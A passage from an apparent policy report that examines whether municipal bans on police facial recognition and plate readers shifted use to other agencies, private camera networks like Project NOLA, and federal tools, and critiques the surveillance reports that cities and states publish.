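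The county sheriff then seemed a possible new source of searches. On February 16, Sheriff Denita Ball disclosed that she had signed an agreement of intent with Biometrica, a vendor that had also been negotiating with the city's police. Biometrica gives agencies access to facial recognition in exchange for booking photos, and the police deal would have involved 2.5 million photos. Kilmer (2026) reports in *Sheriff Plans to Acquire Facial Recognition Technology* that the contract did not need the county board's approval because the county would pay nothing. It still needed the signature of the county executive, who was waiting for the county to finish a policy on the technology.

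If the contract had gone through, an agency in the same county would have had facial recognition just after the city's police gave it up. The chief's order would still have barred his officers from asking for a search, but Austin's officers were under a similar rule when they wrote to Leander.

On February 27, Ball announced that her office would not proceed "at this time". She cited public trust and advocates' concerns about who might get access to the data (Kilmer, 2026, *Sheriff Ball Changes Course on Facial Recognition*). A volunteer on her advisory board told Morales and Gutierrez that the police department's decision might have influenced hers, though he wasn't sure. Many of the same groups had campaigned against both agencies' plans. The restriction on one agency may therefore have helped produce a restriction on its neighbor rather than displacing deployment there.

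Ball's decision ruled out an option that was not yet available. The agencies that ran the earlier searches presumably still have their systems, so the main barrier for Milwaukee's detectives is their own chief's order.

Both the police and the sheriff's office told Morales and Gutierrez in the spring that nothing had changed since February. Blake (2026), in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*, reported in September that prosecutors were still pursuing cases in which police had used the technology before the halt. It was unclear whether defendants and their lawyers had always learned of its use. When the chief announced the ban, the ACLU of Wisconsin said he still had to prove his department would follow it. In late August, it was still asking for independent oversight and for written policies on all police surveillance technology (ACLU of Wisconsin, 2026).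 The evidence that borrowing has stopped is therefore mostly the agencies' own statements.

### How much the counts miss

The known searches were discovered in different ways, and each could easily have failed. In San Francisco, investigators looked into two officers. In Austin, MacMillan used public records requests and documents from anonymous sources. In Milwaukee, the ACLU became curious after a 2024 state appeals court case mentioned the technology. All of these methods might have missed a search that a detective requested by phoning a friend in another department.

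Case files would not supply the missing search records. MacMillan reports that investigators rarely mention face searches in police reports, even where no law restricts the searches. Prosecutors don't present the search results in court, so in most places they don't have to tell defendants about them.

Emails and admissions prove that the restricted use continued through other agencies in San Francisco and Austin. They don't show how often, because the number of unlogged requests is unknown and neither city has a reliable count from before its ban. Records from the agency that runs the searches would be better evidence. If it logged the requesting department for every search, the log would include requests made by phone and results sent in reply to a flier. A fusion center's log from 2017 to 2021 would show whether San Francisco's requests rose after the ban, and how that compared with requests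 from cities without one.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because asking another agency to run a search breaks the rules only where the rules cover such requests. Pittsburgh's ban exempts technology run by other governments, so an officer there could get a search from the state without committing a violation for investigators to examine, and reporters would have less reason to cover it. Comparing cities by their known violations could therefore make the strictest bans look the least effective.

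### What the laws say about borrowed results

The San Francisco Administrative Code forbids departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or information obtained from it. The current text attaches the phrase "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device" to both the technology and the information, so a lawyer could argue that a result from a fusion center's software is allowed.

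Other parts of the law make that reading unlikely. The exception for accidental results applies only if the department did not request them, a condition that would make little sense if departments could freely request them. Another clause lets departments use surveillance data from outside bodies except where the facial recognition ban restricts it. The police department's 2021 bulletin also treated results from outside entities as covered. Proposition E, which voters passed in March 2024, lets police use new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval, but the facial recognition ban still applies.

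Pittsburgh's law takes the opposite approach. Ricky Burgess, then a council member, called the bill "window dressing" and voted for it under protest, because its exemption let police keep using facial recognition through the state. A police spokesperson told MacMillan that the department does not use the technology.

Officials in some cities have had to interpret facial recognition bans themselves. The Markup found that police in two neighboring Massachusetts cities, Easthampton and Northampton, read their bans differently. An ACLU lawyer rejected Northampton's reading, arguing that the law bars the city from spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time.

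| Place | Rule on results from outside | What is known about borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Forbidden, except accidental results that the department logs | Four reported requests and at least seven more alleged |
| Austin | Forbidden, unless the city manager approves an exception for imminent danger | At least 13 searches by Leander's police |
| Milwaukee | The chief's order forbids all use | 18 investigations before the order, and no reported use since |
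| Pittsburgh | Exempts technology run by other governments | Police say they don't use facial recognition |
| Easthampton | Police say they may use results from other agencies but not from businesses | No count |
| Northampton | Police chief says both are allowed, and an ACLU lawyer says neither is | No count |

The bans in Boston, Madison and Alameda, California, have language similar to Pittsburgh's, according to The Markup. When Alameda passed its ban, an assistant city manager testified that the software could still be a resource if the FBI were involved in investigating a crime spree. Madison's police said they could use results that businesses provided. These bans stop police from running their own searches but still let them benefit in several ways from searches that others run.

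Officers in San Francisco and Austin asked other agencies to run searches despite the strict wording of their cities' restrictions. That wording made the requests violations, which gave investigators a reason to open files and Secure Justice a basis for its lawsuit. A city that wants to know how often its police rely on outside searches would do better to require them to log every result they receive from another agency, including those they requested.

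### What the searches were worth to police

Police publicly defend these searches as useful. Milwaukee's chief of staff called facial recognition "a valuable tool in solving crimes", the Milwaukee Courier reported, and the mayor's office agreed. The city's police union objected to the chief's ban and argued for safeguards instead of "removing critical tools altogether", according to KFIZ's *Police in Wisconsin want to use facial recognition technology but face pushback*. Sena, the fusion center director, told The Markup, "The worst thing I can do is hold onto a potential match."

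The records from these cities neither confirm nor refute this view. San Francisco's reported requests found nobody, and Austin's found some suspects whose cases were unresolved when MacMillan wrote. Milwaukee's figure of 18 investigations doesn't include their results. An inspector there said that, to his knowledge, the department had not used a face match as probable cause for an arrest, but a search can help solve a case without being used that way.

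The number of searches is small, but the crimes were mostly serious. San Francisco's officers asked for help with robberies, an assault and a stabbing, and Milwaukee's chief said his department had used the technology only for violent crime. If detectives ask other agencies for searches mainly in such cases, a ban may hinder police less than the fall in searches suggests. But suspects in those cases could still be falsely matched, and it would be less likely that anyone found out how police got their names.

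In San Francisco's stabbing case, facial recognition searches by the fusion center and Daly City found no match. Officer B also sent out three alerts asking for an identification, and a San Francisco officer recognized the suspect 23 days after the crime. Police solved the case without facial recognition, but a match from either search could have given them a name 10 to 16 days sooner.

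## Use that moved to private networks and federal agencies

Police who can't scan faces themselves can also turn to private groups. In New Orleans, a nonprofit scanned faces on the street and sent officers the names and locations of people on its watch list. The officers didn't have to request each search, so the arrangement left even fewer records than the requests in San Francisco and Austin.

### Live alerts in New Orleans

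A 2022 New Orleans ordinance replaced an earlier ban and allowed police to use facial recognition in violent crime and missing person cases. *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the procedure. Investigators had to try other ways of identifying a suspect, get a supervisor's approval and send a photo to the state's fusion center, where more than one examiner had to agree on a match. The ordinance forbade general surveillance of public places, but it let police request facial recognition evidence from a third party in a specific investigation and use evidence that a third party volunteered.

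The relevant third party was Project NOLA, a camera network that former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009. Homes, bars and churches host its cameras, and the city pays it nothing. In early 2023, Lagarde used an $87,000 bequest to buy cameras that recognize faces, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025). About 200 of the network's 5,000 cameras can now do this. When they matched someone to the watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. Officers then looked the person up, went to the location and tried to make an arrest.

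Police could not add or remove names from the list. Lagarde told Schirm (2025), a reporter for the local television station WDSU, that his system scanned only for people with felony warrants. Five months later he described a broader list to NPR, saying he had added some of the roughly 250 people on his own initiative because they seemed to be involved in serious crime (carried by Michigan Public as *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*). The ordinance has no equivalent, since it ties each search to an existing police investigation.

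Nobody has a reliable count of the resulting arrests. The Post found that the cameras played a role in dozens, including the arrests of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. On Facebook, Project NOLA claimed at least 34 between early 2023 and spring 2025. Schirm's July 2025 report gives at least 43 for that year alone, although city police had stopped receiving the alerts in April. Both figures could be right, because Lagarde says he posts about only a small fraction of his matches, and the network also serves state and federal agencies.

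The police department says it has no records of using facial recognition, according to *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* (Wollenweber, 2025), an opinion piece by a security engineer who campaigns against the network. Most of the detailed police reports the Post obtained did not mention the face matches, and the department left all of these cases out of its mandatory reports to the council. Without a list of cases, outsiders can't count the mistaken matches.

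Police and prosecutors defended the alerts as tips from the public. District attorney Jason Williams told the Post that a call from Lagarde was no different from a call from a neighbor who sees a crime through her window. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, told Schirm that "technically, no law was broken", because the ordinance lets police use unrequested results from a system they do not control.

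That defense does not fit every case. In 2024 a detective investigating a snatched cellphone sent Lagarde still images of the suspect. Lagarde searched his recordings for the suspect's clothing, found a clearer view of the face, and used facial recognition to get a possible name. The detective matched the name to photos on social media and obtained a warrant. Lagarde then put the man on the watch list, and a few days later an alert led police to him in the French Quarter. He pleaded guilty to theft. A police sergeant told the Post that the detective had asked only for videos of the suspect, but according to the police report, the detective wanted help "locating the perpetrator".

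### What continued after the pause

Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, after a captain raised concerns. The Post had been requesting records since February and published its investigation in May. Kirkpatrick said she would keep the alerts off until she was sure they were legal, but she supported the technology and wanted the city to run its own system.

The pause turned off the app's face alerts for city officers, but they could still receive the cameras' matches. Lagarde told the Post that his staff still received the alerts and passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email. On May 16, ten inmates escaped from the city's jail. State police sent the inmates' details to Project NOLA, which said its cameras found two of them within ten minutes, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI*. Kirkpatrick said her own department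 had used facial recognition that day to identify one of the escapees.

State and federal agencies continued to receive automatic alerts. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) lists the US Marshals Service, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the federal firearms bureau and Troop NOLA, the state police unit that patrols the city, as recipients. Kirkpatrick complained of a "double standard", according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*.

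This was not necessarily displacement, because Troop NOLA had worked with the network since the summer of 2024, according to a news story in Common Dreams (2025). The pause moved use to these agencies only if they then made more arrests from the alerts or took over cases that city officers would have handled. In December 2025, Lagarde told NPR that he planned a website showing how many facial recognition requests he gets and from which agencies. Figures going back to 2024 would help show whether use moved.

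The council considered legalizing the arrangement. A draft ordinance from two members, Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas, would have allowed live facial recognition for 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The city could have built its own system or signed a contract with Project NOLA. Schirm reports that the draft required a supervisor's approval for each use and quarterly reports that included the suspect's race and whether an arrest followed. These reports would have supplied much of the missing evidence, but the city would have had to permit the surveillance that the 2022 ordinance forbade.

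Opponents objected to rewarding a violation. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that police who could not follow modest restrictions should not get more authority. A new state law also made it a felony for local officials to refuse certain requests from federal immigration agencies, so the draft's ban on immigration use might not have held. The council postponed the vote several times, and Thomas withdrew the ordinance in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR, "I think we've defaulted to a private model."

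The best available figure on whether the pause changed police behavior comes from Project NOLA, which says police requests for its footage fell by nearly 80 percent after May 2025, when supervisors allegedly warned officers that they could be disciplined for using the network (Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*). If face searches fell by the same proportion, about a fifth of them continued. But the figure covers all footage requests, most of which may have had nothing to do with faces, and Project NOLA was in a dispute with the city when it published the figure.

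In that dispute, Lagarde cut off officers' remote access to the cameras in September because the city had given a television producer crime footage. He restored access after meeting Kirkpatrick on November 4, but the live face alerts stayed off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*.

Officers also kept sending Lagarde photos. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an ACLU analysis from April, describes emails that Wollenweber obtained through records requests. In them, officers were still asking Lagarde to locate suspects in November 2025, seven months after the pause. Wollenweber filed a complaint against the officers, but the department dismissed it, saying that sending such a request was not a "use" of facial recognition. Under that interpretation, an officer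 can get a face search from anyone outside the department without it counting as police use.

In a November 5 email, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated" her account, which Stanley presents as a sign that the program was continuing. But a meeting the day before had restored ordinary camera access, so the account may have given her only video. The photos that officers sent are stronger evidence. The department has released no records from after November, and Stanley infers from the earlier emails that the practice went on into 2026.

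### Whether the ordinance drove police to Project NOLA

The network would probably have existed whatever ordinance the city passed. By 2015 it had about 1,500 cameras, and Lagarde was already in regular contact with police dispatchers, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. The city first restricted facial recognition five years later. The face-scanning cameras came from a private gift, and Lagarde has also experimented with facial recognition in Mississippi.

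The ordinance may still have made officers more willing to use Project NOLA. Investigators complained to federal auditors that the approved route through the fusion center was slow and rarely produced a match. Project NOLA offered names within minutes and required no supervisor's signature. But officers might have preferred its live alerts to a slow search even without the city's rules, because the fusion center could not watch the streets for them.

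The restriction had a clearer effect on who controlled the system. Kirkpatrick wanted a city-run network but could not legally build one, so the only live system in New Orleans belonged to a nonprofit that public records laws mostly do not cover. Lagarde argues that nonprofit ownership makes the system more accountable because any host who loses trust can unplug a camera, an option that the people whose faces it scans do not have.

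### The claimed fall in crime

The Marshall Project (2025) notes that supporters credit the network with contributing to a pronounced drop in crime. *New Orleans Reports 70% Drop in Violent Crime Since 2022* (Boudrie, 2026), a police department announcement, puts the combined number of homicides, nonfatal shootings, carjackings and armed robberies at 816 in the first half of 2022 and 247 in the first half of 2026.

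The pause is only a rough, weak test of the alerts' effect, because officers still received tips by phone and state police still received alerts. If the alerts had caused most of the decline in violent crime, it should have risen once city police lost them. Instead, it fell by another 15 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The decline did slow, which a supporter could cite in the alerts' favor. The announcement implies about 290 incidents in the first half of 2025, so crime had been falling by an average of 29 percent a year before then, but a decline that steep was unlikely to last.

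The location of the declines is stronger evidence against the claim. The face-scanning cameras are mainly in the French Quarter, the central business district and the neighboring Warehouse District. The police department's 8th District serves the first two, yet the largest long-term fall in violent crime, 74 percent, was in the 7th District. Other causes could have hidden an effect in the French Quarter, but this is not the pattern one would expect if the cameras had driven the citywide decline.

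The number of arrests also seems too small to explain the decline. The first half of 2025 had about 525 fewer incidents than the first half of 2022. If the 34 arrests that Project NOLA claimed had caused the whole decline by taking offenders off the street, each person arrested would otherwise have committed about 15 of these crimes in six months. The cameras might also have deterred people who were never arrested. Tim Blake, a bar owner who hosts one, told NPR that people behave when someone is watching. But face recognition could deter only offenders who knew about it, and the program surprised even many people who follow local policing.

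Murder fell 39 percent in New Orleans and 23 percent nationally in 2024, according to The Tulane Hullabaloo, a student newspaper. A decline matching the national one would account for more than half of the city's. The police department credits its deployment strategy, investigators and community work, and does not mention facial recognition. President Trump credited the National Guard, but PBS reported that troops arrived only after crime had been falling for three years.

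A proper test would compare streets with face-scanning cameras to similar streets with ordinary cameras, before and after each of two dates, early 2023 and April 2025. Project NOLA knows where and when it installed its cameras. Researchers would also need to know which alerts led to arrests, which neither Project NOLA nor the police department has published.

### License plate readers and the national network

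Cities that restrict license plate readers have a different problem, because their own cameras can supply data for outside searches. Flock Safety, the vendor whose readers New Bedford banned in November 2026, connects its customers' systems, so a police officer in one state can search for a car in data from thousands of cameras in other states. A city may limit how its own officers use the data but still have little control over searches by Flock's other customers.

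Washington State restricts how much local police can help with immigration enforcement. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) found that federal agents obtained Flock data from the state's police departments anyway. At least eight agencies had shared their data directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol also appeared to have searched the data of at least ten departments that had not explicitly authorized access. In other cases, local officers ran searches on behalf of immigration agencies.

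Only the searches that local officers ran for immigration agencies resemble what Leander's police did for Austin. Those searches could be displacement if federal agents asked for them because a limit on sharing had blocked direct access. Where a department had opened its data to the Border Patrol, the state's restriction had failed to stop the use. Where the Border Patrol had access to the data without the department's knowledge, the network had made the use possible from the start, so it had not moved from one agency to another.

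San Francisco had the same problem under a stricter law. California has prohibited its police from sharing plate data with out-of-state and federal agencies for about a decade. A class action that an Oakland firm filed in February 2026 alleges that Flock let out-of-state agencies access the San Francisco police database more than 1.6 million times in seven months, according to American Community Media. That is about 7,500 times a day. The number probably overstates outside interest in San Francisco, since a single nationwide search can query many cities' databases and appear in the logs of each. But it is still a fair measure of how often the city's data was exposed to searches that state law was meant to prevent.

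San Francisco's Human Rights Commission found that police had not violated the city's sanctuary laws, which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. It also found that the department did not know about the Flock setting that gave federal agencies access (Daly and Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *City report on Flock cameras finds no sanctuary violation by SFPD*). These findings do not settle whether the sharing broke the state's law on plate data. But they suggest a large gap in the city's oversight, because officials can't report sharing they don't know about.

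Mayor Daniel Lurie announced new rules in late September 2026. Every search will need an incident report, the police department will review its search logs each month, and the Department of Police Accountability will audit them each year. Officers will need approval from police leadership and a link to an active criminal investigation to see data more than 30 days old. Maxwell (2026) reports in *SF Adds New Flock Safeguards Following Human Rights Commission Investigation* that police have turned off the nationwide search feature, but that the rules do not give them the direct control over it that the commission had recommended.

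Early coverage made the storage limit sound stricter than it is. The deletion in the headline *SFPD will now have to delete Flock data after 30 days* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) applies only to Flock's platform, and the police department keeps its own copy for 12 months. Removing old data from the platform should at least stop other Flock customers from searching it. A month later, *Mayor's 'strong' policies leave police with Flock photos longer* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) found that other Bay Area cities delete their photos sooner. San Francisco's police said that a 2023 city surveillance ordinance prevented them from doing the same, though the supervisors who passed it can change it.

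Critics doubt the new rules will do much. In the EFF commentary *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak Safeguards*, Alajaji, Schwartz and Hamid (2026) argue that the rules will not prevent actual harms. In *San Francisco Tightens Flock Camera Rules, but Privacy Advocate Calls Changes ‘Performative’*, Sturm (2026) points out that similar laws were already in force when the questionable searches took place. The audits will also depend on the reasons officers enter for their searches. Maxwell reports that the ACLU examined 11.4 million Flock searches from a six-month period and found that officers gave no reason beyond the word "investigation" for more than 14 percent of them. An auditor can't tell from that word whether a search was for a murder case or an immigration arrest.

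There is little evidence that San Francisco's plate readers are a substitute for the facial recognition it banned in 2019. The city paid for its 400 cameras with a $17.3 million state grant to fight organized retail theft, and police in many places without a facial recognition ban use the same company's cameras. San Francisco would probably have bought them even without the ban.

### Ended contracts and rival vendors

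Several Bay Area cities have ended their Flock contracts, and San Francisco must decide whether to renew its own in February 2027, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026). A city that cancels could still buy plate readers from another company. To measure how much use has ended, a researcher would therefore have to check each city's later purchases as well as its cancellations.

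Whether officials can switch to another vendor depends on how a city words its decision. Alaska's Matanuska-Susitna Borough banned its own use of plate readers in general, so changing vendors would not get around the ban. A rule that covers only Flock's cameras leaves a city's officials free to buy a rival's. That would be displacement if the council had wanted to stop police from tracking drivers. If it had objected mainly to federal searches, a system with no national network could address its objection.

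Some governments have limited the cameras without removing them. In September 2026, Milwaukee County's executive ordered binding standards for Flock cameras on county property, including rules on who may use the data and how long to keep it. Crowley (2026), in *Directive to Limit Flock Camera Operations on County Property*, also praises the city of Milwaukee for limiting its use and asks the county's other municipalities to reconsider theirs. If they also limit their use, it would be a second case, after the sheriff's decision on facial recognition, in which one Milwaukee agency's restriction led others nearby to adopt restrictions instead of shifting use to them.

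In August 2026, Flock also cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven and introduced a tool that flags unusual searches for review. The ACLU noted that nobody had independently evaluated the tool, and that another new feature lets investigators keep data for longer. Still, unlike a city ordinance, a change to the default storage period can reach towns that never passed a restriction.

### Federal agents with face-scanning apps

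Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can scan faces without help from city police. Since 2025, its agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people on the street and compare their faces with government records. In January 2026, The New York Times reported that agents were using the app in Minneapolis, which has barred its own police from using facial recognition since 2021.

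The ban almost certainly did not cause those scans. ICE used the same app in Chicago, which had no such ban, and the agency was looking for immigration violations, not solving cases for the Minneapolis police. The scans would not count toward the city's diversion share, because federal agents were not running them for the city. But they show that a ban on city departments does little to protect residents from face scanning in general.

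Federal tools could also reach local officers directly. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported in June on a Department of Homeland Security document that outlines plans to issue federal agents' technology to local police. Using such an app in San Francisco would seem to violate the city's ban, but it might be legal under the exemption in Pittsburgh's ban. If police in a city like Pittsburgh began using the app soon after ICE offered it, the app's availability would be a more likely cause than a ban that had been in force for years, although the ban's exemption would have allowed it.

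In September 2026, New Orleans became the latest city to refuse money from a $300 million federal program for high-tech policing (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police*). The refusal affects what the city's own police can buy, but not the Project NOLA alerts that went to federal agencies, which did not depend on city money.

### Clearview AI trial accounts

Officers have also used facial recognition through accounts that their departments did not know about. Clearview AI, the service that Leander's police used for Austin, once offered free trials to individual officers. In 2021, BuzzFeed News published data on searches by people at 1,803 public agencies, including Austin's police department. Many of the agencies had never bought the software.

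These accounts are poor evidence of displacement. The data end in February 2020, before many cities had passed their bans and four months before Austin's restriction, so for most places they show what officers were doing before the law changed. A few cities, including San Francisco, already had bans by then, but BuzzFeed did not say when each agency's searches took place, so a trial search on a San Francisco account could have come before or after the ban.

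The trials do matter for measuring a ban's effect. If a department did not know that its officers were using Clearview, its count of searches before the ban would be too low, and so would any estimate of how many the ban stopped. The department could also miss searches that continued after the ban. In a 2022 settlement in Illinois, Clearview agreed to stop giving trials to individual officers without their employers' approval, which should make secret accounts rarer. For earlier years, a city could ask the company for the dates of every search from accounts registered to its employees' work email addresses.

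## The reports that surveillance ordinances produce

Surveillance oversight ordinances should make tools like the Clearview accounts harder to hide, because they require police to list their surveillance technology and report on it regularly. The reports could also provide evidence about what restrictions do, at little extra cost. So far, most describe a tool's rules and costs in some detail but include very little about its results.

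### From inventory to annual report

The San Francisco Administrative Code required each city department to list the surveillance tools it already had within 60 days of the law taking effect in July 2019. For each tool, the department writes an impact report explaining how the tool works, what it is for and how it could affect residents. It then drafts a use policy setting out who may use the tool and for what. An advisory board on privacy and the city's Committee on Information Technology hold hearings on the draft, and the Board of Supervisors votes on it. The first annual surveillance report is due within 12 months of that vote. Later reports are due every two years, although they are still called annual, and the committee can extend the deadline.

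A department generally has to wait for the supervisors to approve a policy before adopting a new tool. It can keep using a tool it already owned while approval is pending, so it loses nothing if the vote on that tool is delayed.

The San Francisco Police Department missed the original 180-day deadline for submitting impact reports and policies on its existing tools. In *Allegation of 19B Violation* (2023), its reply to a complaint from Secure Justice, the department blames the volume of work. The city's 32 departments would have had to submit more than 180 impact reports and as many policies by January 11, 2020. The committee had three full-time employees to process them, at about two documents a day. It set later deadlines, and the pandemic delayed some of them. By September 2020 the committee had approved seven policies for the whole city, six of them for drones. The supervisors approved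 the first tools in July 2021, two years after the law took effect.

The department also had staffing problems. A hiring freeze from 2020 to 2022 limited the unit that drafts its policies, and a single policy on privately owned cameras took more than 12 hearings. In May 2023 the department created three positions for policy writing, and it planned to submit one tool a month starting that August. The workload is a convincing explanation for the backlog in the first year or so, but a less convincing one in the fourth. Since March 2025, the committee has had to publish the number of tools in use without an approved policy every six months, so outsiders should at least be able to follow the backlog.

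### What an annual report leaves out

The San Francisco Police Department's *POL Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Annual Surveillance Report 2024* (2024) is a completed form of 14 sections. It lists about 300 cameras, with 400 planned, a one-time installation cost of $350,000 and yearly costs of $1.2 million, with all costs paid from a state grant. It also names more than 200 California agencies that received plate data. The department reported no complaints, no violations and no accidental receipt of facial recognition results.

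The answer on violations is weak evidence, because the department also reported that it had not internally audited the technology. The list of agencies includes no federal or out-of-state agency, but the city's Human Rights Commission later found that the police had not known about the Flock setting that gave federal agencies access.

The form includes a question on whether the tool has been effective and a request for three to five sentences of explanation. The department answered yes and wrote that the cameras had helped the city sustain a fall of 33.5 percent in property crime and 14 percent in violent crime. It also wrote that they had led to arrests for retail theft, carjacking, robbery and sexual assault, but didn't say how many arrests. The form has no questions about how many searches officers ran, how often the cameras misread a plate or how many drivers police stopped by mistake.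 The crime figures cover the whole city, with no comparison to places without the cameras, so they could have been the same even if the cameras had contributed nothing.

The San Francisco Police Department's *POL ASR Non-City Entity Camera ASR*, which covers police use of private cameras, gives a better answer to the same question. The department credited live monitoring with 64 arrests in the first three quarters of 2023, 53 of them for narcotics. The report doesn't give the hours of monitoring this took or show how many of those people officers would have arrested anyway. Officers also used recorded footage from private cameras every day, but the report doesn't count those uses. Each department chooses its own measure of success, so San Francisco's reports are hard to compare with each other and harder to compare with another city's.

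### New Orleans's records of each search

After the New Orleans council voted to lift the city's facial recognition ban in 2022, the city required police to document every request to use the technology. They had to record the officer, the crime, the grounds for suspicion, the suspect's demographic details, the supervisor who approved the request, any match and the outcome of the investigation. The police had told the council that they kept no such records of their earlier use, so there was no baseline to compare the new records with.

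Ng (2023), in *'Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist'*, analyzed nearly a year of these reports for Politico. Police made 19 search requests. They canceled two after identifying the suspect in other ways, and two more failed because the crimes were not eligible. The remaining 15 searches produced six matches, three of them wrong. The only arrest came in September 2023, 11 months after police regained access to the technology.

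Even these detailed records leave room to disagree about what counts as an error. A council consultant had reviewed the first nine months and classed two of five matches as bad. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) describes another of the five. Police arrested a different man in that case and noted that the person the software picked out had not been in the area during the homicide. Ng counts that match as wrong too, for a total of three.

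Police discovered these errors because other evidence contradicted the match. In one case, monitored jail calls led them to the real gunman. A wrong match in a case that police never solve might not appear in the count.

The numbers are also small. Three wrong matches out of six are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 96 checked matches, which is 16 years of data at New Orleans's rate of six a year.

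All 15 requests in the first nine months were for Black suspects. By the end of the period Ng studied, 15 searches had been completed, only one of them for a white suspect. Council member JP Morrell called the police's use of the system "wholly ineffective and pretty obviously racist". The department replied that race does not determine which images it submits. The reports cover only requests, so a researcher can't use them alone to test that claim, which would require the race of suspects in every eligible case with a usable picture, including those in which police requested no search.

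The reports changed few minds on the council, and a slim majority still supported the technology. Morrell and other opponents thought the figures proved them right. Eugene Green, who had introduced the measure to lift the ban, told Ng that if the technology solved one crime in ten years without abuse, it would be a victory for residents. By that standard, a low match rate was no reason for him to change his position.

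The reports also left out Project NOLA's live alerts. According to a news account in the AI Incident Database, the reports contained only one case that led to an arrest since October 2022, while Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests over roughly the same period. ASIS International describes a federal audit that found 19 requests in 2023 and only one match that helped investigators. A legislator elsewhere who relied on the official figures would have concluded that New Orleans police made little use of facial recognition, even though officers were receiving live alerts on their phones.

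The same reports would be difficult to produce for live facial recognition. A network scanning thousands of faces a day could have to report millions of scans each quarter, according to another article in the AI Incident Database. A count of alerts, stops and mistaken stops would be much shorter and more useful.

### Search counts from Massachusetts

Massachusetts collects its figures from the agency that runs facial recognition searches, a kind of record that is missing for San Francisco and Austin. Since July 2021, Massachusetts police have generally been able to request a search only with a court order or in an emergency. The state publishes a table listing the date of each request, the officer and department, the suspected crime and the number of matches.

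The Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2022) lists eight requests and no matches in a year. The 2023 report lists 14 requests and six potential matches, and the 2024 report lists 45 requests and 14 potential matches. Two requests from September 2023 appear in both later reports, so the total is 65 requests and 20 potential matches in about three years.

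In the 2024 table, 26 of the 45 facial recognition requests concerned theft, fraud or break-ins. Seven were attempts to identify a dead person, and only three concerned homicide or rape, although police usually defend the technology by pointing to violent crime.

The state has no official figure for the period before the law. *Facial Recognition Searches*, the first report from the Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security, explains that state police used the technology in 2020 but did not separate attempts to identify an unknown person from other uses, such as checks for fraudulent licenses. Documents that the ACLU of Massachusetts obtained through a lawsuit show that the motor vehicle registry had for years run searches for police and immigration agencies "hundreds of times per year".

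If that means at least 200 a year, the eight requests in the 2022 report represent a drop of at least 96 percent. The older number may include kinds of searches that the new count excludes, so the true drop could be smaller, but it is still large enough to suggest that the state's rules reduced official use. Requests then rose more than fivefold in two years, possibly because detectives became more interested, record-keeping improved, or both.

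The tables also allow a rough check for displacement because they include the officer's department. They list no requests from the police departments of the eight cities and towns with bans that Taliaferro studied, although one entry gives an officer's name without a department. Those eight places have about a fifth of the state's population. If requests had been proportional to population, their police would have made about seven of the roughly three dozen requests from city and town police.

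However, the number of requests doesn't closely follow population. Norwood, a town of about 30,000, made four, while Lowell, a large city without a ban, made none. The lack of requests from the eight places with bans is therefore weak evidence that the bans stopped their police from making them. State troopers could also have requested a search while working on a case in one of the eight places, and the tables would not show it. At least one request seems to have come from inside Boston, where the ban covers the city government but not private universities. In July 2024, a detective from "Simmons PD", apparently the campus police of Simmons University, got a potential match in a theft case.

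The law also requires data on the "individual characteristics" in each request. In the 2024 table, every entry in that column records only that the request came with photos. The reports have no figures on arrests, wrong matches or race.

### Virginia's empty reports

Virginia designed a more thorough reporting form but got no data from it. Its 2022 law allowed local police to use facial recognition again if they adopted a policy and reported their use. The *Facial Recognition Technology Guide for Agency Reporting Requirements* (2023), from the Virginia State Police and Department of Criminal Justice Services, calls for a separate record of each query. The record includes the agency that ran the query, any agency that requested it, both agencies' case numbers, the offense, and the race and gender of the person in the picture.

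Under the guide, all searches for the same person on the same day also count as one query, so checking four photographs of one suspect is one query and four searches. Without such a rule, two departments could report numbers that differ fourfold for the same work. Counts of license plate searches can be even more misleading. VCIJ at WHRO (2026) found that officers in Norfolk, Virginia, ran nearly 900 searches for a single car after its driver hit an officer and fled.

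Virginia's law requires a count of the cases police closed because of a facial recognition lead. The guide replaces this count on the grounds that nobody can separate the lead's effect from that of the other evidence. Its measure is whether the person the examiner offered as a lead turned out to be involved in the case. Police can determine this more reliably, although a "no" could mean either that the match was wrong or that police lacked evidence against the right person.

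No Virginia police department reported using facial recognition in 2023 or 2024, according to the state's Department of Criminal Justice Services in *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). The agency then surveyed 199 departments to find out why. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, three said they had used the technology. Two of them had withheld their data because of ongoing investigations, which the law permits, and the third didn't know it had to report.

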